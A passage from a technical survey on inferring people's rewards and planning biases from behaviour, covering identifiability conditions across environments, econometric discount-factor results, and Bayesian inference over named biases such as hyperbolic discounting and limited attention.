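Now suppose the door sticks, so that crossing fails half the time, and the rewards are unchanged. The indifferent person still stays in the kitchen half the time. The person who likes the study now stays there 58 per cent of the time, because the unpleasant attempt to cross succeeds less often. We can therefore use behaviour in this second world to distinguish two reward functions that we could not distinguish in the first.

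Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues generalises this. The demonstrators in both worlds must have the same reward function and the same known λ, but the transition probabilities or the discount factors must differ. Theorem 1 gives one expression for the reward in each world. Setting the two equal yields

λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

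for each state and action. These are nk linear equations in the 2n unknown values of v₁ and v₂. If the worlds differ enough, the equations determine the values up to a constant, and the reward is then determined up to a constant as well. The unknown constant is harmless.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that a computer can check for whether two worlds "differ enough". The condition uses a matrix built by placing I − γ₁T₁ₐ beside I − γ₂T₂ₐ for each action a and stacking the results, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ contain the transition probabilities under that action in the two worlds. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. For the house with the sticking door, the rank is 3, as required. In their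 tests on random worlds with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was the required 35 in all 100 draws. The condition also held on a grid of 100 squares where a move went to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.2 in one world and 0.4 in the other.

The rank test is pass or fail, but an observer with limited data also needs the worlds to differ by a good margin. If crossing failed only one time in ten, the person who likes the study would stay in the kitchen 51 per cent of the time instead of 50, and the observer would need to see several thousand choices to notice. Both papers warn about this. Rolland and colleagues show that when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, the equations must pass the test by a margin proportional to the estimation error for the conclusion to be safe.

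Some rewards cannot be identified however many environments we observe. Suppose part of the state is the weather, which the person's actions don't affect. A liking for sunshine adds the same amount to the Q-value of every action, so it never affects a choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, when the state includes a variable of this kind. Their example from finance is a firm that chooses its investment while productivity fluctuates independently of that choice. With 400 states, the matrix used to test identifiability had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward up to a constant.

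This gap is harmless so long as the helper can't change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for when every reward function that fits the observed worlds also yields the best policy in a new one. In a grid with wind, observing four demonstrators who faced different wind patterns was enough to plan correctly for other wind patterns, although the reward itself remained ambiguous. Restricting the form of the reward also helps identify it. When they assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, the data determined all three weights exactly.

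Observing a person in a single world with a deadline can provide the kind of information that observing several worlds would. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kim and others, assume that the reward stays the same over time and that the value of each final state is known. On the last step the person has no further choices to plan for, while at earlier steps their choices also depend on rewards further into the future. Each number of remaining steps therefore acts like another task with the same reward. The method requires that there be some time at which the person could be in any state, and that different plans distribute the person's time among the states in sufficiently varied ways. It fails, for example, if the person must alternate between two groups of states, because adding c to every reward in one group and subtracting c/γ from every reward in the other would not change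 any choice.

### Separate rewards and an unknown planner

All these results assume that the observer knows the planner and that the reward is the same in every world. In the multi-task problem, the rewards r₁, …, r_N may be unrelated, and the observer doesn't know λ, γ or the demonstrator's beliefs about the transition probabilities.

Theorem 1 shows what follows. Pick any noise level λ, any discount factor γ, and any rule that turns the true transition probabilities of a world into believed ones, T̂ᵢ. The rule could be the overconfident one from the two-lane grid, with any exponent. Then choose any function vᵢ for each task and set

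rᵢ(s, a) = λ log πᵢ(a | s) + vᵢ(s) − γ Σ T̂ᵢ(s′ | s, a) vᵢ(s′).

With these settings, a single planner turns rᵢ into πᵢ in every task, so it fits all the data perfectly. Since the settings were arbitrary, no number of tasks can reveal whether the demonstrator is impatient, careless or overconfident.

The other tasks also add nothing to what the observer knows about r₁ by itself. For any planner in this family and any reward that fits the first task under that planner, the formula gives rewards that fit the remaining tasks. Each new task adds n(k − 1) observations and nk unknown rewards, so the number of unknowns grows by n more than the number of observations. If one reward applied in all N worlds, there would be N·n(k − 1) observations and only nk unknown rewards, plus the few settings of the planner. With three actions, two worlds would give 4n observations for 3n rewards.

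Economists reached a similar conclusion about dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to study decisions such as when to retire. These models describe a person who maximises discounted utility, but whose tastes receive a random shock in each period. One common distribution of the shocks gives the same choice probabilities as Boltzmann rationality. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, prove that for any discount factor, any distribution of shocks and any utilities for one reference option, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the choices. They credit Manski with an earlier special case, which is that every record of choices fits a person who has a discount factor of zero and so never thinks ahead.

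An observed policy can exclude a planner only if the planner could not produce that policy from any permitted reward. The planners above can produce every policy in which all actions have positive probability. To learn about the planner, an observer has to restrict either the rewards or the planner.

### The degenerate planners in several tasks

The degenerate decompositions of a single policy make this concrete, because different evidence eliminates different ones.

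Since a planner also takes the world model as an input, the indifferent planner can return π₁ in world w₁, π₂ in world w₂, and so on, without using a reward. But it cannot return different policies for two tasks in the same world. If a person on the two-lane grid walks to the restaurant in one task and to the kiosk in another, and the grid is the same, something other than the world model must account for the difference. The observer has to know that these are two tasks, since otherwise an indifferent planner could choose between the destinations at random.

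This rules out the strictly indifferent planner but not all similar ones. A planner could return "restaurant" whenever the first entry in the reward function is positive and "kiosk" otherwise, using the reward as a label with no connection to what the person likes. Only a preference for simple or sensible planners rules it out.

If each task has its own reward, observation cannot rule out the greedy planner, which considers only immediate rewards, because the observer can construct a new r_π for each task. Observation can rule it out when one reward must explain conflicting choices in two worlds. Suppose the person on the grid wants the same meal both times, but takes the upper lane when there is no ice and the lower lane when there is. A greedy planner would make both choices only if the first step into the upper lane were worth both more and less than the first step into the lower lane,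 which is impossible. The anti-greedy planner is ruled out for the same reason.

Negation survives all of this, because

(−D)(wᵢ, −rᵢ) = D(wᵢ, rᵢ) = πᵢ

for every i, whatever N is. Common rewards don't help, since if r is the same in all the worlds, so is −r. To remove the negated planner, the observer needs an assumption that treats a reward and its opposite differently. Both of the extra assumptions that Shah and colleagues consider do so.

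| Planner | One world, two behaviours | One reward, conflicting choices in two worlds | One known-reward task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Excluded | Survives | Survives |
| Greedy | Survives | Excluded | Excluded if the person gives up an immediate reward for a later one |
| Anti-greedy | Survives | Excluded | Excluded unless the person always takes the lowest immediate reward |
| Negated sensible | Survives | Survives | Excluded if the opposite reward would have led to other behaviour |

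A single task with a known reward is not enough to identify the planner either. It does not rule out the indifferent planner, which produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. It also does not rule out a planner that follows different rules in different worlds, planning sensibly for the reward in this one and for the negated reward elsewhere.

### What a common noise level adds

A shared planner does have a use even when the rewards are separate, provided that the observer knows its general form. Consider choices between two options that end the task, so that there is no future to plan for. If a Boltzmann-rational person chooses option A with probability p, then

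log(p/(1 − p)) = (r(A) − r(B))/λ.

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time and one job over another 95 per cent of the time, giving log-odds of 1 and 2.94. Without knowing λ, the observer can't say how large either difference in reward is. But if λ is the same in both tasks, the choice of job matters about 2.9 times as much to the person as the choice of drink.

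We learn nothing new about either task's reward alone by observing the other. But the shared noise level λ limits which pairs of rewards are possible. This matters to a helper who has time to assist with only one of the two decisions and so must compare the rewards at stake. If each task had its own noise level, that comparison would be meaningless.

But the assumption is unsafe, because people may think harder about jobs than about drinks. If λ were a quarter as large for the job, the same percentages would mean the job mattered only 0.74 times as much as the drink.

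### Measuring impatience with delays

Holding the reward fixed across tasks reveals much more, and a small example shows how an observer can then detect a bias. A person chooses between a small reward r_S now and a large reward r_L after a delay of t steps. There are four tasks, with delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the person makes no other choices while waiting. If d_t is the weight that the person gives to a reward after t steps, with d₀ = 1, the log-odds of choosing the large reward are

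l_t = (d_t · r_L − r_S)/λ.

Let r_L = 4, r_S = 2 and λ = 1. The table compares an exponential discounter with γ = 0.8 and a hyperbolic discounter with weights 1/(1 + t).

| Delay | Exponential weight | Log-odds | Chooses the large reward | Hyperbolic weight | Log-odds | Chooses the large reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 88% | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 77% | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
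| 2 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 64% | 0.33 | −0.67 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.048 | 51% | 0.25 | −1 | 27% |

The observer sees only the percentages, from which the log-odds follow. Subtracting the log-odds at neighbouring delays removes r_S:

l_t − l_{t+1} = (d_t − d_{t+1}) · r_L/λ.

Dividing one such difference by the previous one removes r_L and λ as well. For an exponential discounter the result is always γ. The data in the table give

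(l₁ − l₂)/(l₀ − l₁) = 0.64/0.8 = 0.8,

and the next ratio, 0.512/0.64, is 0.8 too. The observer has recovered the discount factor without knowing either reward or the noise level. The rewards then follow up to scale: r_L/λ = 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 and r_S/λ = 4 − 2 = 2.

The hyperbolic discounter's successive ratios are 0.33 and 0.50. No exponential discounter with fixed rewards could produce two different ratios, so the observer has found a bias without a task whose rewards are known.

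The choices don't determine the scale or the sign of the rewards. Rewards of 40 and 20 with λ = 10 give the same percentages. If a person disliked both outcomes, with rewards of −4 and −2, and had the negated planner, they would also make exactly these choices.

The result depends entirely on the reward being the same at every delay. If the large reward could vary from task to task, the exponential data would also fit a much less patient person with γ = 0.5 who values that reward at 4, 6.4, 10.24 and 16.4 at the four delays. Such a person would have to enjoy a meal more the longer they had waited for it. That is conceivable, and the percentages can't rule it out.

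The result also depends on the assumed shape of discounting. Economists often use a simplified model of present bias in which a reward after t steps has weight βδᵗ for t ≥ 1. The factor β lowers the weight of every delayed reward, and δ is an ordinary discount factor. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If r_L is 3.33 and r_S is 1.33, the log-odds are 2, 0, −0.67 and −1, the same as the hyperbolic discounter's. The observer can tell that the person discounts non-exponentially, but not whether the large reward is worth 2 or 2.5 times the small one.

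In principle, a fifth task with a delay of 4 would distinguish between the two shapes. The hyperbolic discounter would choose the large reward 23.1 per cent of the time and the present-biased discounter 23.7 per cent, so the observer would need to see about 20,000 choices to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. The planner may therefore be identifiable by the definition, which assumes unlimited data, but not in practice from watching a real person.

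### Exclusion restrictions in economics

The delay tasks rely on what econometricians call an exclusion restriction, the assumption that something which changes the person's future prospects does not affect their immediate reward. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) collects real examples. Under one American drug insurance scheme, patients paid 25 per cent of their costs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and all of their costs between $2,510 and $5,726. A patient who looks ahead starts to economise before spending reaches $2,510, while one who ignores the future does not change until then. If the same prescription has the same immediate value and price at two levels of spending below that threshold, a difference in purchases between these levels shows how much weight the patient gives to the future.

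Magnac and Thesmar's earlier result uses a different restriction. They compare the values of two plans: choosing some option now and the reference option next period, or choosing the reference option in both periods, with optimal choices afterwards. They assume that the difference in value is the same in two states. This gives a linear equation for the discount factor, which has a single solution as long as the states differ in their prospects. Abbring and Daljord object that hardly anyone could judge whether this assumption holds in practice, because the difference depends on future values. They add that applied papers often cite the result as if it concerned immediate rewards.

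If the restriction is on the immediate rewards, the equation is no longer linear and may have several solutions. Abbring and Daljord construct an example with three states and two options in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the choices exactly. This can happen because a person who cares little about a large difference in prospects can make the same choices as one who cares a lot about a small difference. The size of the difference depends on the discount factor because the discount factor affects what the person will choose later. The delay tasks avoid this problem because the person makes no choices while waiting.

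They prove that only finitely many discount factors fit, apart from possible solutions arbitrarily close to 1. At most ρ fit if choosing the reference option for the next ρ periods makes the person's situation independent of today's choice. In problems about when to stop doing something, ρ is typically 1, so the discount factor is unique.

Exclusion restrictions are also useful because they can be tested. Without any restriction, for any possible record of choices, some set of utilities will fit. If no discount factor fits the choices under a restriction, the observer learns that either the rewards were not the same or the planner has some other form.

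More complicated planners need more restrictions. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that identifying both β and δ takes at least two restrictions. Magnac and Thesmar show that a known end date does not replace a restriction, because it does not identify the discount factor if utilities can change between periods. This agrees with the deadline result of Cao and colleagues, which required the reward to stay the same over time.

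Most of this work also sets the utility of the reference option to zero. This doesn't affect how well the model fits, but it can change the model's predictions about a new situation, which are what a helper needs. Schneider shows in *Identification of Time Preferences* that the discount factor can be identified without this convention if outside events change the probability that a person will not be free to choose.

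### Several people with unknown patience

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem, in which several demonstrators act in the same world, share the same reward, and differ only in their discount factors, which the observer doesn't know. In one example, intensive-care doctors agree on the goal but differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator.

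A system of linear equations determines whether any reward function fits all the policies under a proposed set of discount factors. Each added demonstrator adds more equations than unknowns, so wrong discount factors should become harder to reconcile with the data. Yao and colleagues tested this by trying all combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01. In a small test world with two demonstrators, every pair they tried had a reward function that fit perfectly, and about 40 per cent of these reward functions led to large errors in new tasks. With three demonstrators, only the true discount factors had a reward function that fit, in this world and in two grid worlds.

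The jump from two demonstrators to three is encouraging, but it comes from three small simulations in which the observer knew the policies exactly. Yao and colleagues leave open when the reward is identifiable in general. They also tested a method for demonstrators who choose optimally, without noise. In the small world, it estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which were in the right order but did not match the true values. An optimal demonstrator gives the observer less information about the rewards because it makes no mistakes whose rates the observer could learn from.

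Yao and colleagues' success comes from the common reward and does not carry over to tasks whose rewards are unrelated.

### Correcting a bias that the observer knows

Suppose an observer knows exactly how the person plans and wants to help by keeping the person's reward but replacing the biased planner with a better one. Skalse and Abate show that behaviour in one world generally doesn't provide enough information to do this.

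They study naive and sophisticated discounters with Boltzmann noise and any discount function, in worlds where every episode ends after a limited number of steps. As in Theorem 1, the policy determines the reward only up to one arbitrary number per state. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of what the same person will do in the same world, but it matters when the planner changes. Suppose at least one action in such a world affects where the person goes next, and a second discount function gives a different weight to a reward one step ahead than the person's does. Then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under the person's discount function but different behaviour under the second. The two reward functions can also have different optimal policies under exponential discounting.

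The house with two rooms shows the same effect. The person has a discount factor of 0.5 and crosses half the time. Suppose a helper regards that discount factor as short-sighted and wants the best plan for a discount factor of 0.9. If the person has no preferences, every plan is equally good. If the person likes the study but dislikes the walk, the best plan is to go to the study and stay there. Setting v to −2 in the study instead of 2 gives a third reward function that fits the behaviour, and the best plan is then to stay in the kitchen. So the helper can't tell which room to recommend, even though it knows the bias exactly.

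For a hyperbolic discounter, it is not even clear what a correction should aim for, because the person's preferences reverse along the way. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* planner to the naive and sophisticated ones. It keeps the preferences it had at the start, so on the two-lane grid without ice it would walk past the kiosk to the restaurant. The reward function doesn't determine whether a helper should side with the person's original preference for the restaurant or their later preference for the kiosk, because that is a question about values.

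Observing a second task can resolve the ambiguity about the reward itself, at least if the person discounts exponentially and the planner is known. An observer who had also watched the person in the house with the sticking door would know the reward up to a constant and could work out which room a more patient person would choose.

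## Inferring a named bias shared across tasks

An observer rarely knows a person's bias exactly. More often, the observer suspects a few familiar biases but doesn't know which one the person has or how strong it is. The observer can then give each candidate adjustable parameters and use the person's behaviour to choose among them. For example, the constant k of a hyperbolic discounter can represent impatience, and the exponent n from the two-lane grid can represent overconfidence.

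Let θ stand for the full description of a planner, meaning both the candidate and its parameter values, and let D_θ be that planner. By Bayes' rule,

p(θ, r₁, …, r_N | data) ∝ p(θ) · Π p(rᵢ) · p(dataᵢ | D_θ, wᵢ, rᵢ),

where the product runs over the N tasks. The priors p(θ) and p(rᵢ) say how plausible each planner and each reward function was before anyone watched the person. The last factor, the likelihood, is the probability that the planner D_θ would produce the actions seen in task i if the reward were rᵢ. To compute it, the observer runs the planner and multiplies the probabilities that it gives to the observed actions.

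Each reward rᵢ appears in the factors for its own task and nowhere else, whereas θ appears in all of the likelihoods. If someone told the observer the true θ, the problem would fall apart into N unrelated ones. The tasks therefore inform one another only through θ. Summing over the rewards makes this explicit:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) · Π mᵢ(θ), with mᵢ(θ) = Σ p(rᵢ) · p(dataᵢ | D_θ, wᵢ, rᵢ).

The quantity mᵢ(θ) is the likelihood of the behaviour in task i, averaged over the rewards the person might have had, weighted by their prior probability. If any reward is allowed, many planners can fit every task perfectly. Averaging helps distinguish them because a perfect fit that requires one unlikely reward adds little to mᵢ(θ). Under Bayes' rule, a planner that needs an unlikely reward in task after task therefore becomes less probable relative to one that doesn't. This makes the conclusion about the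 planner depend on the prior over rewards.

### Five stops at a snack shop

Suppose a person passes a snack shop in each of five tasks and stops every time. The observer considers two planners, "tempted" and "optimal", and gives each a prior probability of 0.5. In each task, the person likes the snacks either strongly, with a prior probability of 0.3, or mildly. A tempted person stops with probability 0.8 if the liking is mild and 0.9 if it is strong. An optimal person stops with probability 0.1 if the liking is mild, because they have better things to do, and 0.9 if it is strong.

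The average likelihood of a stop is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83 for the tempted planner and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34 for the optimal one. After one stop, the probability that the person is tempted is 0.83/(0.83 + 0.34) ≈ 0.71. After five stops, it is 0.83⁵/(0.83⁵ + 0.34⁵) ≈ 0.99.

From these numbers, a stop in the first task raises the probability of strong liking to 0.27/0.34 ≈ 0.79 if the person is optimal, but only to 0.27/0.83 ≈ 0.33, hardly above where it began, if the person is tempted. The observer averages the two values, weighting each by the current probability of that planner.

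| Stops seen | P(tempted), strong liking rare (0.3) | P(strong liking in first task) | P(tempted), strong liking common (0.9) | P(strong liking in first task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

In the third column, the probability of strong liking rises after the first stop and falls after the later stops, which took place in other tasks. An observer who analysed each task separately would put it at 0.46 in all five tasks.

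The right-hand half of the table starts from a prior of 0.9 on strong liking. The average likelihoods are then 0.89 and 0.82, so a stop is likely under either planner, and five stops raise the probability of temptation only to 0.60. The behaviour is the same in both halves, so the near-certainty in the left half depends as much on the assumption that strong liking is rare as on what the person did.

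Observing more tasks doesn't correct a bad prior. For example, an optimal person who strongly likes the snacks in 90 per cent of tasks stops 82 per cent of the time. An observer who believes that strong liking is rare expects a tempted person to stop 83 per cent of the time and an optimal one 34 per cent. On average, each further task makes this observer more certain that the optimal person is tempted.

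A more careful observer might treat the frequency of strong liking as an unknown shared by all the tasks. A stopping rate of 82 per cent then fits either a tempted person who likes the snacks strongly in a fifth of the tasks or an optimal person who likes them strongly in nine tenths. If every frequency is equally plausible beforehand, the odds in favour of temptation level off at 8 to 1 as the number of observed tasks grows. This is because a tempted person's rate must lie between 80 and 90 per cent, while an optimal person's could lie anywhere from 10 to 90, so a rate near 82 per cent is more probable under temptation. A stop in a single task where the observer knew the liking was mild would provide about as much evidence, because its probability is 0.8 for a tempted person and 0.1 for an optimal one.

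The list of planners is itself a prior, because it gives zero probability to every planner not on it. It therefore rules out the indifferent planner and the negated one, under which the person dislikes the snacks and stops for them by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumption about planners is needed here, and a short list of familiar psychological biases is a fairly natural way to make that assumption.

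### Hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues carried out this kind of inference for two biases at once. Their planner values an action a in state s, viewed from a distance of d steps, as

EU(s, a, d) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where the expectation covers the next state s′ and the action a′ that the person expects to take there. When the person acts, d is zero and the choice is Boltzmann-rational. The naive and the sophisticated discounter differ in a single number. To predict a′, the naive one evaluates the options at distance d + 1, as the present self ranks them. The sophisticated one evaluates them at distance zero, because by then the next reward will be immediate.

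The model represents an agent's possibly false beliefs as a probability distribution over facts such as whether a shop is open, and the agent updates this distribution when it sees the shop. Each agent has a reward function, an initial belief, a value of k, a noise level and a type, which is naive, sophisticated or non-discounting. Evans and colleagues gave all of these uniform priors over bounded ranges, divided the ranges into a grid, and computed the posterior by going through every combination of values.

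In the doughnut example, a person sets out for a vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way, despite having had an identical doughnut shop closer to the start. The model yields two explanations, a very high noise level or naive discounting. If the person is a naive discounter, the café must be worth more to them than the doughnuts, or they would not have set out for it, but not so much more that they could resist the doughnuts on the way. The posterior therefore constrains the two rewards relative to each other without determining the value of either.

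When the person instead takes the long way round to the café, and a noodle shop near that route is closed, a false belief could explain the detour instead of temptation. The person may have been heading for the noodle shop, thinking it was open, and settled for the café. What we can infer about how much they value the noodle shop therefore depends on whether they thought it was open. If they knew it was closed, we learn nothing from the route about their taste for noodles.

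Evans and colleagues also combined three episodes in which one person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, even though they had chosen it less often. This inference comes mostly from the detour, which a person who preferred doughnuts would have had no reason to make. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could account for the detour only as noise. The probability of a café preference rose when Evans and colleagues made high noise less probable in the prior, so this result too depends partly on the observer's assumptions.

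The three episodes share a reward as well as a planner. In the formula above, a single r replaces r₁, r₂ and r₃, which makes the problem much easier than if the person's tastes could change between walks.

### The comparison with human judges

The real preferences of a person in a drawing can't be checked, so Evans and colleagues compared the model with people's intuitions. In one experiment, 120 participants saw two episodes in which a person headed for the café, then saw the same person either walk into the doughnut shop or take the detour. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation was rated highest for the walk into the doughnut shop, and avoiding temptation was rated highest for the detour.

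Another experiment left out the earlier episodes and didn't say whether the person's beliefs were accurate. Participants, 31 for one walk and 40 for the other, wrote their own explanations. Few fell outside the categories the model could express, and the participants and the model agreed on the three most plausible ones. Both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. The model does so because a discounter takes either path only within a narrow range of rewards, which makes the average likelihood under temptation low.

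For the three combined episodes, 54 per cent of 50 participants inferred a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues compare this share of people with the model's 0.59, although the model's number is a different measure, its degree of confidence in that inference. They report a margin of 7 percentage points on the 54 per cent, which already includes an even split. If each participant gave one yes-or-no answer, the usual 95 per cent margin would be nearer 14 points.

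The first two experiments are better evidence that the model accounts for biases roughly as people do than that its inferred preferences are right. Agreement with people is a weak test of those preferences because the judges and the model's designers share most of their assumptions about what people want. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgment as a priority.

### What drivers overlook

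People also plan with an incomplete picture of their surroundings. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, treat this as a bias to be estimated from driving. Their driver first selects a set C of objects to think about, such as cars, traffic cones and patches of ice, and then drives optimally as if nothing else existed. The probability of selecting C is proportional to

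exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + Σ bⱼ φⱼ(s, C)).

V(s, π_C) is how well the resulting plan π_C would actually turn out, and |C|, the number of objects in the set, represents mental effort. A driver guided by these two terms alone would notice the cars that matter and ignore a parked one across the street. The remaining terms represent the bias. Each φⱼ measures a feature of the set, such as the number of ice patches in it. For that feature, the weight bⱼ is positive if the driver tends to notice ice and negative if the driver tends to overlook it. A driver from southern California might have a negative weight for ice.

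The observer sees the driving but not the set C, so they must add up the probability of the observed path over every set the driver might have had in mind. Banerjee and colleagues then pick the weights that make the paths most probable, which is equivalent to taking the peak of the posterior under a uniform prior. They assume that the rewards are known in every task, so only the bias remains to be inferred from the behaviour.

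They first tested the method on a small grid with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 10 for hitting a cone and a penalty of 100 for hitting a parked car. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights for ice, cones and parked cars, and observed each driver 125 times in 25 layouts. The estimates matched the true weights well for cones and ice but less well for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that almost any driver in this model attends to parked cars, whatever the bias. The bias therefore hardly changes the driver's behaviour, which makes it difficult to infer.

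In a second test, Banerjee and colleagues checked whether an ordinary reward could imitate the bias. They fitted a standard IRL model to 100 drives by an agent that tended to ignore ice. They gave the model the true rewards, let it add a bonus for driving on ice, and adjusted its noise and discount factor. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original, sometimes missed the goal, and mostly visited one of two ice patches, whereas the original had used both about equally. That model failed to imitate the bias, but a bonus for ice is a very restricted kind of reward. Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that a separate reward for every state and action could reproduce any choice frequencies in which no action has probability zero. Such a reward would predict the driving on that grid but would not help predict it on a different one.

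For a more realistic test, they used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real traffic recordings. In each scene, the driver had to yield, merge or change lanes. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, but the driver under study was again simulated. It was a neural network trained to drive, and the experimenters hid all but one of the other vehicles from it. Three weights determined which vehicle stayed visible, based on its position relative to the driver's heading, the direction that vehicle was heading, and whether it was approaching.

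Banerjee and colleagues created 215 such drivers and gave the method 80 nine-second trajectories per driver, or 12 minutes of driving. It recovered all three weights reliably. In trials with 1.5 to 75 minutes of data, the error stopped falling at around 12 minutes.

This is encouraging about how much data the method needs, since it works from driving alone, without eye tracking. But the simulated behaviour came from the same model used to interpret it. Real drivers notice more than one vehicle and shift their attention as a scene unfolds, while the simulated drivers chose what to attend to at the start and kept to that choice. Banerjee and colleagues leave the use of human data and joint inference of the rewards to future work.

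### How far ahead a person plans

Another natural parameter is how much a person thinks before acting. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one and walks to it when it is easy to find. When the path to the orange star is harder to work out, though not longer, the agent goes to the blue star. No reward would make an optimal planner behave this way. A Boltzmann-rational planner doesn't explain it either, because its mistakes depend on how much the options are worth, not on how hard they are to evaluate. A limit on how many steps the agent can search does explain it.

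Jacob and colleagues infer this limit, which they call the budget, together with the reward. In a simulated maze with five exits and agents whose budgets ranged from 1 to 20 steps, their model predicted 44 per cent of held-out moves exactly, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly. They attribute the remaining errors entirely to the rewards, which suggests that a planner of known form may be easier to infer than the rewards.

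They also applied the model to human chess games, where everyone's goal is to win. It predicted about 44.2 per cent of moves correctly, only slightly more than a rival model that adjusts a different feature of the search (43.8 per cent) and plain imitation (42.1 per cent). The inferred budgets were more informative than the accuracy, and they grew with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game. Models that predict moves almost equally well can therefore describe the player quite differently, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

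An observer who can choose the tasks may learn faster. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, look for tasks that best reveal how many steps ahead a person plans and how many facts they hold in memory. They use a game in which a player pays a small fee to uncover rewards hidden in a branching tree and then picks a path through it. A player with a short memory forgets the rewards uncovered earliest. Dubey and colleagues score each tree by its expected information gain, the average amount by which the player's behaviour should reduce the observer's uncertainty. No single tree was best for every purpose. The tests used simulated players and known rewards, and the same calculation with unknown rewards might favour other trees.

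### Preferences and planning in language models

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, by Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), comes closer to the full posterior because it treats the preferences and the planner as unknown. The demonstrators are three language models playing games about shared resources with a scripted partner. The preferences are weights on the player's own earnings, the partner's earnings, the inequality between those earnings, and the environment. The planner has five parameters: a discount factor, the probability of looking only one step ahead, the noise level, a tendency to repeat the last action, and the rate of completely random choices.

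The priors on these parameters favour patient, far-sighted and nearly noiseless play. This is a mild form of the near-optimality assumption, which the data can outweigh. Abels and colleagues also make the preference weights sum to one, which fixes the scale of the rewards.

Experimenters can tell a language model what to value, which they can't do with people, and then compare the estimated weights with the intended ones. Abels and colleagues wrote 23 sets of instructions with a definite target, such as caring only about the environment. Across the three games, the estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at between 0.87 and 0.92. Individual estimates could still be far off. For players told to care only about the environment, the intended weight on it was 1, but the average estimate was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. They may have followed the instruction less closely in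 the second game, or the assumed planner may have fitted their play there less well, but we can't tell which from the estimates.

Fitting the preferences and the planner together predicted unseen choices better than assuming optimal planning. When Abels and colleagues carried both sets of parameters from one game to another without refitting, the predictions usually matched or beat those of an optimal player with the intended preferences. This is good evidence for the fitted pair, but weaker evidence that the fit separated preferences from planning correctly, because both sets of parameters were transferred together. Abels and colleagues accept that joint estimation doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate the two.

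Researchers have estimated attitudes to risk in a similar way. Abels and colleagues cite Buchanan and Foster, who in 2026 estimated the risk preferences of language models from the probabilities of their choices. Economists usually treat risk aversion as a preference, but one could also treat it as a mistake that a helper should correct. The parameter can be estimated with Bayes' rule in either case, so whoever draws up the list has to decide whether it belongs to r or to D.

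None of these studies estimates one shared planner alongside a separate unknown reward for each task. Evans and colleagues held the reward fixed across episodes, and Jacob and colleagues held it fixed across agents. Banerjee and colleagues and Dubey and colleagues took the reward as known, while Abels and colleagues fitted each game separately. Their successes are therefore little evidence of how well the method would work when the tasks share only the planner.

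### Biases missing from the list

Bayes' rule compares only the candidates it is given. Suppose the person in the snack example underestimates how long a stop takes, and so stops 95 per cent of the time however much they like the snacks. If the observer had included this planner and given all three planners the same prior, it would be the most probable after five stops, at 0.66, and temptation would have a probability of 0.34 instead of 0.99. A helper would also act differently, because a reminder of the time is more useful to this person than a route that avoids the shops.

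Nothing in the original calculation would have shown the observer that a bias was missing from the candidates. The tempted planner predicts a stop 83 per cent of the time, so five stops in a row look ordinary. The observer can detect a missing bias only when every candidate predicts the behaviour badly, and a flexible noise level can mask even that poor fit.

Completing the list of biases is difficult because they don't share a neat common structure. *What are biases anyway* constructs many toy agents with biases and finds none of the biases very universal. Each kind of bias needs its own code, and biases can interact. Evans and colleagues wrote their agents in a programming language that inverts such programs automatically, so adding a bias takes only a few lines of code, but someone still has to think of the bias.

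*AutoToM* (2025) automates part of this step. Earlier methods fixed the variables in advance, whereas *AutoToM* proposes a model of the agent for each situation and revises it repeatedly. It infers mental states such as beliefs and goals, and would need to be extended to infer systematic planning errors.

### The cost of solving the planner

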